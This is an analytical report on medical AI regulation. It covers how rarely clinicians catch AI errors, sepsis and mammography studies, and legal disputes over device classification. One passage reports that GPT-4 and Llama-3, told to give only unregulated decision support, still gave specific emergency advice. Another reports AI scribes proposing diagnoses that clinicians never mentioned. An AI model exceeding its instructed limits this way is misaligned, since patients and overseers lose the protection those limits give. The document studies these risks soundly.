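If the software fails mainly on patients who would also puzzle a doctor, staff will catch fewer of its errors than their general accuracy suggests, which complicates the harm equation.

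### Missed cancers and false alarms

The sepsis example suggested that staff would find it harder to catch a missing warning than a false one. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment, published in *Radiology* in July 2026, that tested both kinds of error. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers examine mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The final set of 60 included 14 cancers that the tool had missed and 14 normal scans on which it had marked something as suspicious.

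Working alone, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the tool had missed. With the tool, the figure fell to 39%. For normal scans with false marks, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%, so readers using the tool caught the same proportion of both kinds of error. Perhaps they took a low score, or the absence of a mark, as reassurance in both cases.

Eye tracking partly explained the fall in detection. On the missed cancers, readers with the tool fixed their gaze on the image slightly less often and for slightly shorter periods. These differences were only a few percent, far smaller than the fall in detection, so readers may also have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it.

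Missing advice may also be the larger danger with language models. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on questions that family doctors and other generalists had sent to specialists. Omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test, made up more than 80% of the potentially severe errors. A doctor who checks each line of an incomplete plan may find nothing wrong, because every statement in it can be correct.

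### Measured catch rates in the harm equation

In the earlier sepsis calculation, ten patients died if staff caught 90% of errors. The next table uses the same invented figures except for the catch rate.

| Where the catch rate comes from | Catch rate | Deaths in the sepsis example |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 80 |
| Chanda and colleagues, physicians in dermatology | 34% | 66 |
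| Chen's experiment, cancers that the AI missed | 39% | 61 |
| Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists | 45% | 55 |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | about 62% | 38 |
| Computer readings of heart tracings | about 75% | 25 |

These numbers can't reliably predict deaths from real sepsis software, because the tasks and users differ, but they are useful for checking a maker's assumptions. A company that enters a 90% catch rate in its risk analysis is assuming better reviewers than any in the table. If reviewers caught only 34% of errors, the software's error rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.15% of cases to keep deaths at ten.

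### Swedish screening and Kenyan clinics

Results are often better in trials that measure the combined performance of clinicians and AI. The largest of these, MASAI, tested AI in Sweden's breast screening programme, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

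A single radiologist might miss a cancer on a mammogram with a low score, so the researchers counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. Among the 105,934 women in the trial, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). This met the trial's test for being no worse than standard screening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that screening with AI also detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%.

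The data are too weak to support the headline claim that AI cut interval cancers by 12%. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, a difference of 11. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 13 between two groups of that size. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers, which is based on even fewer cases.

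MASAI is still strong evidence for this way of working, since it followed women in routine screening and showed that one radiologist could safely replace two for most scans. But it does not show how often radiologists caught the software's errors, because the total would look the same whether the software gave few cancers a low score or the radiologists found the ones it underrated.

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested an AI tool that checks clinicians' work. It built the tool, AI Consult, on OpenAI's GPT-4o. AI Consult runs in the background while clinicians fill in the patient's record and responds to what they have written with a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert, but they can keep their decision.

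*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Independent physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, though the reviewers did not know which clinicians had used the tool.

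*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial in the same network that enrolled 9,691 patients in 2025 to look for effects on patients. Clinicians with AI wrote better notes and treatment plans, but treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients, compared with 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured AI but was still compatible with no effect. The trial was too small to detect rare serious harm, which the researchers say would require more than 100,000 patients.

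Individual patients may still have benefited. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinician credits AI Consult with helping her find an infant's heart defect.

### Good advice that clinicians ignore

Clinicians also err by not fully following sound advice. In the Kenyan trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The panel judged their response unjustified in 716 cases. Even if these included all 42 faulted alerts, the other 674 unjustified responses were to alerts the panel had not faulted.

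Penda had seen this before, in the first month of the earlier rollout, when clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many problems unresolved as colleagues who couldn't. Managers then showed each clinician their own figures and offered coaching, and the number of unresolved alerts fell. The improvements that Korom and colleagues measured therefore came from active management as well as the software.

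American doctors also fail to use good advice from AI. In a randomised study, Wu and colleagues gave difficult cases to 101 generalists, some of whom had access to GPT-5.4. The doctors wrote better plans with AI than with conventional resources, but often omitted appropriate steps that the AI had recommended. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the AI's own.

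Older trials found that merely giving physicians access to a language model helped them little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested 50 physicians in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that those with a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

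The same doctor can trust wrong advice too much and dismiss good advice too readily. A hospital that only tells staff to be more sceptical may catch more errors but lose some of the benefit of good advice. Clinicians need to be able to tell good advice from wrong advice.

### Why average benefit and poor error-catching can both be true

CORA answered 644 questions correctly and 92 wrongly, a ratio of seven to one. Physicians gained 104 right answers on the questions it got right and lost 17 on those it got wrong, for a net gain of 87, or 11.8 percentage points. If they had caught none of the 92 errors, their accuracy would still have risen from 70.8% to 78.4%.

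More generally, let *e* be the AI's error rate, *g* the gain in accuracy when it is right, and *l* the loss when it is wrong. AI improves the average whenever

**(1 − e) × g > e × l**

For CORA, *g* was about 16 percentage points and *l* about 18. If physicians kept behaving the same way, the system would help on average until it was wrong in almost half of all cases, so an improved average is very weak evidence that people catch errors.

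The sepsis example is similar. The software missed 200 of 1,000 patients, and alert staff would have found 140 of them. If staff using the software found only 39% of the 200, as Chen's readers did, they would find 78. Staff and software together would still recognise 878 patients, compared with 700 for staff alone, but they would miss 62 whom alert staff would have found. A hospital could reasonably buy the software on these figures, but it could not reasonably tell the regulator that staff will catch the software's mistakes.

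A trial of software for reading lung tissue shows that the harm can be small when the AI is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the displayed prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations (2.3%). Under the study's strict definition of harm, adopting a wrong prediction made a pathologist less accurate in 12 observations, a tenth of those with wrong predictions. Accuracy fell in 20 further observations for other reasons.

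### What changes the catch rate

Expertise helps professionals catch the AI's errors but doesn't guarantee that they will. The very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many errors as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 residents in breast imaging, also found a strong protective effect of more advanced training, though its sample was too small to establish the size of the effect. Wrong advice still misled the physicians in Pakistan, who had taken a course on judging AI output. The trial can't show whether the course helped because it had no untrained group for comparison.

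AI explanations have a mixed record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI. Their accuracy rose to 88.5% when they also saw a map of the areas that influenced the AI, but this further gain could be due to chance.

Citations seem to have more effect, both helpful and harmful. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in its citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a citation supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The physicians had judged the basis for the recommendation, which is roughly what the FDA hopes for. This check worked when the citation was visibly irrelevant but mostly failed when it looked convincing. The numbers are small, and physicians who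 already leaned towards CORA's answer may have read its citations more generously.

Seeing several possible answers might encourage more thought than seeing one, as the FDA assumed in 2022. The Spanish assistant displayed a list of possible diagnoses, and doctors may still have followed its errors. But none of these experiments gave one group a single answer and another group a list, so they don't show whether the FDA's old rule was justified or whether the agency was right to relax it.

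A doctor who commits to a view before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with, but CORA still led physicians who did this to abandon 17 correct answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tried AI as both a first and a second opinion, and both arrangements beat conventional resources. Whatever its effect on judgement, writing down an answer first leaves a record from which a hospital can later calculate how often the AI changed a right decision into a wrong one.

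**Time pressure** is the factor the FDA relies on most, but these experiments provide the least evidence about it. Wu and colleagues say that it undermines human oversight, but none of the experiments described here, including theirs, varied the time available. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, so ample time doesn't ensure that doctors catch errors. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its answers are hard to check. That fits the high catch rate for heart tracings, and it would make human review a poor safeguard for a sepsis score based on forty values.

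### From test cases to a night shift

Researchers include many wrong outputs in their experiments because studies with few errors would have to be enormous. The AI was wrong in 30% of the main set in the 2023 mammogram experiment, in half the cases given to the group that received flawed output in Pakistan, and in at least 28 of Chen's 60 scans. A doctor who sees 20 outputs a day from software that is wrong 1% of the time would see about one error a week, after about a hundred outputs that gave no reason for doubt.

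Vigilance may well fall under those conditions, and Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can itself make errors harder to detect. If so, laboratory studies overstate how often professionals catch errors in practice. Participants in an experiment also know someone is watching them, and after seeing a few obvious mistakes they may start to look for more.

Other differences suggest the opposite, that the experiments understate how often professionals catch the AI's errors. A written case has no patient who looks ill, no worried relative and no colleague to ask. On a ward, a doctor who wrongly accepts advice may also see the patient again an hour later and change the decision, but the experiments record only the first decision and so miss errors caught afterwards.

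Evidence from real care is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which doctors received a chatbot's assessment of patients before seeing them. The researchers could not reliably tell these doctors' notes from those of colleagues who had received no assessment, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. This does not show that they caught its errors, because the notes would have been just as hard to tell apart if the doctors had barely read the assessments.

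### What would prove that review works

A trial like MASAI can justify using a product, because patients care about the result, whether it comes from the software or the professional. But to regulate the product more lightly because a professional reviews its output, a regulator has to see what the professional does when the output is wrong. If the whole benefit comes from the software's accuracy, nothing protects patients when that accuracy drops.

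The sepsis company could run its software on several similar wards, with the scores visible on some and hidden on others. Doctors who did not know which wards could see the scores would later establish who had sepsis and when it began. For every missed case, false alarm and late warning, the company would record what staff did and how soon. The wards with hidden scores would show how many similar patients staff recognise without help. The sample would have to include night shifts and the least experienced users, because an average over senior doctors at midday is a poor guide to how a new nurse performs at night.

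Such a study would have to be large. To measure a catch rate of around 80% to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the company needs about 250 wrong outputs (1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 0.05²). With an error rate of 1%, that means following about 25,000 assessments, and more if the same few nurses handle most of them. The company needs 250 missed cases and another 250 false alarms, since staff may catch one kind of error more reliably than the other.

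A cheaper way to test whether professionals catch AI errors is to plant some. Airports insert pictures of imaginary weapons into baggage scans to test their screeners, and a radiology department could similarly add old scans with known cancers, each with a falsely reassuring AI score, to the day's work. Nobody should give a real patient a false sepsis score, so the sepsis company would have to use invented patients in a simulated shift. If it kept errors rare and included ordinary interruptions, the test would resemble work on a ward more closely than six written cases at a desk do.

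If staff caught 200 of 250 wrong outputs, a cautious regulator would assume a catch rate of about 75%, the lower end of the range, rather than the 80% observed. In the sepsis calculation, that means planning for 25 deaths instead of 20. The company would also have to repeat the test after any update that changed the kind of mistakes the software makes, because nurses who have learned to distrust a low score when a blood result is missing may not recognize the new mistakes.

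## Do the risk classes match the real risk? Disputes over misclassification

A company will seldom run such a test unless a regulator asks for it. Regulators decide what to ask for based on the product's risk class, or on whether device law covers the product at all. A misclassified product can therefore stay in use for years without anyone collecting the evidence that would reveal the mistake.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

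Hospitals have long used software much like the hypothetical sepsis product. Epic Systems, whose electronic records software many American hospitals use, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it without FDA review.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. The model's AUC was 0.63, substantially lower than Epic had reported, while random guessing would give 0.5. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues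 (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, cite a figure showing that 12% of alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct alert.

Epic disputed the study. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A regulator reviewing the model before sale would have had to choose a definition, but without a review the company could choose its own, and hospitals learned of the disagreement three years later.

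The first version also used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could look accurate just by reflecting that suspicion. The model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across hospitals in the external tests cited in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with Epic's own tests, and it beat the first version at every site. The researchers set each site's alert threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. At that setting, only 13% to 26%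 of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To catch one case that would begin within 12 hours, staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts.

The 60% excludes anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, because the model can't score patients reliably that early without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If we count those patients as missed, the model caught about 42% (0.7 × 0.6) of all cases there, though some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that nobody needed a warning.

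To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more patients, and it would not have learned this from an approval based on Emory's results. A stricter risk class would therefore have helped more with the first version's poor accuracy than with the differences between hospitals.

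The FDA has listed sepsis alerts as devices since its September 2022 guidance, and in April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through the De Novo route. But guidance does not take products off the market, and in August 2025 Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using the second version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues could not run both versions silently side by side because the hospitals depended on them for patient care.

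The FDA did review OsteoDetect, the software that looks for wrist fractures, in the same year that Epic released its sepsis model. A missed fracture is much less likely to kill someone than missed sepsis. The difference in treatment probably had more to do with the type of input than the risk, because software that analyses an X-ray can't use the exemption for clinical decision support, while a maker of software that reads patient records could at least argue that it qualified.

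### The makers who wanted to be regulated

Companies sometimes argue that their software is a medical device. In a 2014 decree, France required software that helps doctors prescribe drugs to pass a national certification, which covered safety and other matters such as displaying prices. Snitem, a trade association for medical technology, and Philips France challenged the decree. They argued that at least some of this software was already a medical device under EU law and carried the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU requirements. If so, France could not demand a second certificate.

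The French court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether software could be a medical device if it did not itself act in or on the human body. The *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) sided with the companies. It held that the software's purpose matters, and that whether it acts on the body directly or indirectly does not. A program that compares a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering, to detect interactions or excessive doses, has a medical purpose and is a device. A program that only stores or transmits data is not a device, and neither is one that displays the contraindications from a drug's instructions.

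The court also allowed makers to divide a product into modules, so that only those with a medical purpose need the CE mark. In the sepsis product, the module that calculates a score would be a device, even if staff saw only a coloured mark, but a module that stores blood results would not.

Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe this decision as the court's first on stand-alone software as a medical device. It rules out the common argument that assistive tools cannot be devices because a doctor decides whether to act on their output. EU law also has no equivalent of the US exemption for software that lets a doctor review the basis for its recommendations, so the same drug-interaction checker could be a device in the EU but not in the US.

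But the judges decided only whether the software was a device, not which class it belonged to. The directive then in force put software in lower classes than today's rules do, so device status could mean less outside checking than the French scheme required. Under the current Rule 11, the same software would normally need assessment by a notified body, so a company that won the same argument today would face more outside checking than it would have then.

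### A skin app in Hamburg

The German companies OnlineDoctor and Dermanostic both let patients send photographs of a skin problem to a dermatologist. Dermanostic's app also asks questions that depend on the patient's earlier answers. A dermatologist then makes a diagnosis and may issue a prescription. Dermanostic had put its app in class I. OnlineDoctor sued, arguing that the app belonged in class IIa or higher.

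Dermanostic argued that its app merely passed information on without analysing it. The Regional Court of Hamburg accepted the app's class I classification in January 2024, but the Higher Regional Court reversed that decision in June, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) explains. Rule 11 covers software that is meant to "provide" information for diagnosis or treatment, and the judges held that software can provide information without producing it. The app's changing questions also shaped what the dermatologist learned.

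*OLG Hamburg zum Inverkehrbringen medizinischer Software*, an account by another law firm, CMS, gives more of the court's reasons. The judges thought that separating "simple" from "qualified" information would create uncertainty, and they noted that the app's photographs and answers were usually the dermatologist's only basis for a diagnosis. They also refused to limit class IIa to software that makes care decidedly riskier than a visit to a doctor's office, so the app's class did not depend on whether it actually left patients worse off.

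A&O Shearman's *Telemedicine software under scrutiny* objects that the patient provides the information and the app only forwards it. It also argues that the court should consider the concrete risk, which seems modest because a dermatologist can ask for better pictures. OpenRegulatory, which advises device makers, points out that MDCG 2019-11 lists telemedicine systems among communication systems, which are not medical devices. It says the court's reasoning would make a fax machine or WhatsApp a medical device.

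The comparison with a fax machine goes too far, because the app is designed to ask about a rash and choose its next question based on the answer. But the objection about the guidance is fair. The court did not need to decide whether the app was a device, because both companies agreed that it was. CMS suspects that Dermanostic wanted device status to qualify for reimbursement and for tenders by health insurers.

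DocCheck's *Derma-Rechtsstreit* reports that both companies were bidding for a contract with Techniker Krankenkasse, a German health insurer. OnlineDoctor was also selling its own product in class I. The product had entered the market under the older directive, so a transitional rule let it stay in that class while the company worked towards class IIa. The higher class was therefore a more immediate problem for Dermanostic than for OnlineDoctor, which had demanded it.

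DocCheck also describes a circular from a dermatologists' association that cited a consumer test in which a doctor at Dermanostic mistook a melanoma for a benign change. The association was not a neutral observer, because it had previously had a cooperation agreement with OnlineDoctor. Even if the account is accurate, it provides little evidence about the software. A notified body could check whether the app produces sharp pictures and asks sensible questions, but it would not assess the dermatologist.

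Dermanostic stayed online. Its co-founder said after the ruling that no service had to stop. A modified version of the app later avoided the ban, according to Medtech Insight's *Modified Dermatology App Now Escapes Ban As German Court Cases Continue*.

### WHOOP's blood-pressure estimates

In 2025 WHOOP, which makes fitness wristbands, sold a feature that estimated the wearer's blood pressure each morning. It called this a wellness feature, since US law does not treat software as a medical device if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease.

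The FDA disagreed, arguing in its *Warning Letter* (2025), sent on 14 July, that a blood-pressure reading is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the maker writes beside it. It pointed to the coloured gauge that showed a target range and to WHOOP's claim of "medical-grade" insights. WHOOP's disclaimers did not change the FDA's view, because the product was designed to do what a blood-pressure monitor does and some people were already using it to monitor their hypertension.

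The agency also described how a wrong reading could harm someone. A wearer with high blood pressure is reassured by a falsely low reading. When a doctor later measures a high value, both blame nerves at the clinic because the wristband shows normal readings at home. Treatment comes late or never, and the wearer may have a stroke. In this example, the wristband's error also leads the doctor to discount the measurement that should have exposed it, much as the faulty sensor on the 737 MAX confused the pilots who were supposed to correct MCAS.

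WHOOP kept the feature on sale. On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its wellness guidance. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) notes that this departs from the agency's position in the WHOOP case. A wearable that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now count as a wellness product if it is intended strictly for wellness and meets certain conditions. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026), the maker must avoid clinical claims, thresholds and advice on treatment. The product may suggest seeing a professional, but it may not name a disease or call a reading abnormal.

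The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its *Closeout Letter* (2026) said the agency did not intend to enforce the device rules against the modified product, and cited WHOOP's changes and the new guidance. SGB Media's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature* reports that WHOOP had trained its model on more than 32,000 nights of sleep and stood by the model's accuracy, which the company said the FDA had never questioned.

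In 2025 the FDA judged the product by what it did and what could happen if it failed, but in 2026 it gave more weight to the stated purpose. The new labelling may make some wearers less likely to treat the number as a diagnosis. But a falsely low reading can still reassure someone who needs treatment, and the agency gave no new evidence about that danger when it closed the case. The conditions may also reduce safety in one respect, because a wristband that displays a very high reading without comment can stay outside device law, while one that explains the reading as a sign of hypertension cannot. Honigman's *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies* adds that falling under the wellness policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

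### Language models that give device-like advice

A general-purpose chatbot can raise the same problem without measuring anything. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 medical scenarios and told them to provide only the kind of decision support that US law leaves unregulated. The models largely complied for preventive care, but in emergencies they readily gave the kind of specific advice that the FDA would treat as device output.

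Both models are now old, so the study is a poor guide to the quality of current advice. It is still useful as a test of the legal categories, because it showed that instructing the models to stay within them did not reliably work. Later studies, such as the one by Wu and colleagues, have focused on whether the advice is safe. A patient is even less likely than a doctor to notice the omissions those studies found.

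These systems can stay outside device law because their makers sell them for general purposes. The Court of Justice relied on a similar distinction in the Snitem case, because EU lawmakers had stated that general-purpose software does not become a device merely because someone uses it in health care. The distinction makes sense for a word processor, but less so for a chatbot when a nurse enters a patient's pulse, temperature and blood results and asks whether they suggest sepsis. The chatbot is doing roughly the same job as Epic's model, and nobody has measured its error rate on that hospital's patients.

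The FDA's reasoning in the WHOOP letter might lead to a different answer. If a disclaimer can't change the purpose of a blood-pressure estimate, it probably can't change the purpose of a specific diagnosis either. A chatbot company could reply that blood pressure has few uses outside health, while its product also writes letters and code, and that it can't foresee every question. That is a good reason not to regulate the whole model as a device, but this argument is weaker if the company advertises health advice or builds a separate health feature.

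The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* lists wellness chatbots among the products whose status had become less clear. It says the 2026 guidance only partly addresses the problem, by explaining how the policy applies to wearables.

### Three readings of the new Rule 11

In Europe, experts disagree even about what the Commission's rewrite of Rule 11 would do. deGRANDSON's *Most SaMD to be reclassified as MDR Class 1*, by the head of a training company, predicts that the vast majority of medical software will be in class I and will not need a notified body. Gleiss Lutz instead warns that class I would be almost empty. COCIR seems to share that concern, since its own matrix allows non-serious uses in class I. Borrás, in *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*, expects little change because almost all medical software would remain in class IIa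 or above.

The first reading relies on the opening words, "class I, except", which make class I the default and suggest that exceptions are rare. But the exceptions cover critical, serious and non-serious situations, and every disease belongs in one of the three, so no disease is left in class I. deGRANDSON's own summary places non-serious situations in class IIa, which contradicts its headline.

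In a more careful version of the optimistic reading, a reader who knows that the Commission aims to match N12 might apply the non-serious exception only to software that treats or diagnoses, as if the draft already contained GAIA's correction. Other software for non-serious conditions would then stay in class I.

Gleiss Lutz and Borrás mostly agree about the outcome. Gleiss Lutz compares it with the promised relief and finds that the wording may not deliver it, while Borrás compares it with the classes that makers already use. Both descriptions are right if class I contains almost no medical software today and almost none after the reform.

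COCIR finds another phrase, "risk of causing", too open to interpretation. It could mean the risk of death from the disease or from a wrong output. The choice of reading matters a great deal for low-impact software used with very ill patients. Sepsis, for example, is always dangerous, but a chart of blood results adds little danger of its own.

Under the current text, the prediction that most software will move to class I is the least convincing, though lawmakers could still change the text. Craven (2026), in *MedCon*, reports that Fabien Roy, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, expects the rule to be among the most debated parts of the reform because nobody can say clearly what it will change. Osborne Clarke's *Planned EU medtech changes and codified Helsinki procedure support consistent qualification* (2026) predicts that some software will move to a lower class, but not products whose failure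 could cause serious harm.

COCIR (2017) raised this complaint when the current rule was new. It objected that no software with a medical purpose could be in class I, and that the rule accounted for the severity of harm but not its probability. In terms of the harm equation, the rule includes the harm per uncaught error but leaves out the error rate and the catch rate. Some overclassification is therefore almost inevitable, because a reliable tool with well-checked outputs gets the same class as an unreliable one for the same disease.

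### Too low, too high or outside the system

The disputes involve different kinds of error, and people sometimes allege opposite errors about the same product.

| Product | How the maker or the law treated it | Alleged error | Who benefited from that treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model, first version | Hospitals used it without FDA review | Outside regulation | Epic, and hospitals that wanted a tool quickly |
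| French prescribing software | France required its own certificate | Wrongly treated as outside EU device law | French authorities, which kept control over prices and content |
| Dermanostic's app | Class I | Too low for the appeal court; some critics would not regulate it at all | Dermanostic |
| WHOOP's original feature | Sold as a wellness product | Outside regulation | WHOOP, and wearers who wanted the estimates |
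| General chatbots | Not sold as devices | Outside regulation when they give specific medical advice | Developers, and users who get cheap advice |
| Software for non-serious conditions in the EU | Usually class IIa | Too high, if N12 is right | Notified bodies, and makers that already have certificates |

The Epic model is the clearest case of a mismatch with real risk, because researchers measured its errors and the illness is often fatal. The evidence on Dermanostic's app mostly concerns the law. The appeal court found that class I did not fit the wording of Rule 11, but nobody showed that the app harmed more patients than an ordinary consultation would have.

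A class that is too low can harm patients, but it saves the maker money. OpenRegulatory estimates that auditors charge €40,000 to €80,000 for a class IIa assessment, not including the cost of preparing the documents, and deGRANDSON describes a six-figure barrier for small companies. A class that is too high can protect established companies from new rivals and deprive patients of useful tools, usually without their finding out that the tools existed.

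### Who can challenge a class?

In the EU, no notified body reviews a maker's choice of class I, so the first outsider to question it may be a national authority or a competitor. Taylor Wessing explains that German competition law lets a company sue a rival whose device is classified too low, because the rival gains an unfair advantage by avoiding the cost of certification. CMS considers this remedy unusually strong by international standards. But a company has little reason to sue over a dangerous product that doesn't compete with its own.

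The Commission's reform, as Osborne Clarke describes it, would add two procedures. If a maker and a notified body disagreed about a device's class, either could take the dispute to a national authority. An authority could also challenge the class of a device already on sale. In either case, the authority would consult other member states within 30 days and normally decide within 90 days of the referral. If another state objected with good reason, an expert panel would give an opinion before the authority decided.

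The first procedure would not cover class I products that no notified body has seen, so much would still depend on whether an authority decides to check them. A separate procedure would let makers, developers, notified bodies, authorities and the Commission ask an expert panel whether a product is a device at all. Hospitals and patients are not on that list, although they may be the first to notice that a supposedly harmless tool has become important.

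In the US, the decision to act lies mainly with the FDA. The WHOOP case took eleven months from warning to closure, and the feature stayed on sale throughout.

Authorities do not seem to publish regular figures on how often they challenge a product's class. OpenRegulatory claims that a maker could still bring class I software to market in Hamburg when it probably no longer could in Berlin, perhaps because Hamburg's authority was understaffed. That is one consultant's impression, but it fits a system in which each authority sets its own priorities. The reform would require authorities to publish the results of their coordination on classification, which would at least make their decisions easier to count.

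The known disputes can't fill this gap, because they are not a random sample. Epic's model attracted researchers because hundreds of hospitals used it and a university had the records to test it. Dermanostic drew attention because a rival had a contract at stake, and WHOOP because its product was famous. A small company with a misclassified app and no determined competitor may never appear in a court report. Products placed in too high a class are also hard to find, since some makers give up before launch.

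Suppose 1,000 software products are in class I, competitors sue over five of them, and courts find four in the wrong class. That 80% rate can't be applied to all 1,000 products, because the competitors chose cases they expected to win. The true share of misclassified products could be 2% or 50%.

A regulator could get a better estimate by drawing 200 class I software products at random from the EU's device database and asking independent reviewers to classify each one. If they found 30 in the wrong class, the estimated misclassification rate would be 15%, plus or minus about five percentage points. The reviewers would also need to see the products in use, because a class that is correct on paper can be wrong for the way a hospital relies on the software. The sample would also miss any chatbot or wristband whose maker never registered it as a device.

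## What happens when a function grows, or is relied on more, after deployment?

Even a perfect sample would show only how well the classes fit at the time of the review. Afterwards, makers release updates, hospitals connect products to each other, and staff come to rely more on them. Function creep can therefore start with the maker or with the users. Most legal controls apply only when somebody changes the product or its official purpose.

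### Note-takers that began to suggest diagnoses

AI scribes record a conversation between a doctor and a patient and turn it into a written note. Once makers had built scribes on language models, they could easily add letters, billing codes and, in some products, suggested diagnoses.

The UK has raised the threshold at which an AI scribe becomes a medical device. In April 2025, according to the news site PharmiWeb, NHS England and the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), treated any scribe that summarised as a device. The NHS told makers to register such tools in class I. Under the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published in July, a scribe can summarise, draft a discharge letter or suggest codes for conditions that someone named aloud without being regulated as a device, as long as a clinician reviews the result.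 It becomes a device if the maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests by itself.

In one MHRA example, a company sells a scribe for administrative work, with disclaimers, but includes a "generated insights" button that offers possible diagnoses. The scribe is a medical device despite the disclaimers. If a scribe gives decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability of a disease, it belongs in class IIa and needs outside certification. Adding one button can therefore mean that a product previously not regulated as a device needs an external audit. The MHRA tells makers to reconsider a product's status every time they change it.

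A plain summary can also be dangerous. If it leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, another doctor may later prescribe the drug. Under the MHRA's approach, such a scribe is still not a medical device because its purpose is administrative, and the patient depends on the clinician noticing the omission. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), uses a nearly identical example of a discharge letter but adds the condition that the product "does not determine what is relevant" in the patient's record. That condition comes closer to addressing the danger, but it is hard to see how software could summarise a long record without deciding what is relevant.

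The best evidence that AI scribes have taken on new functions comes from Australia. *TGA weighs in on AI discussions*, published by the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, quotes a 2025 report by the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the country's medical device regulator. Users said in the report that scribes frequently proposed diagnoses or treatments the clinician had not mentioned. Developers maintained that their products only summarised notes. When the TGA began a review later that year, Information Age's *TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare* reported that most scribes did not yet have such features.

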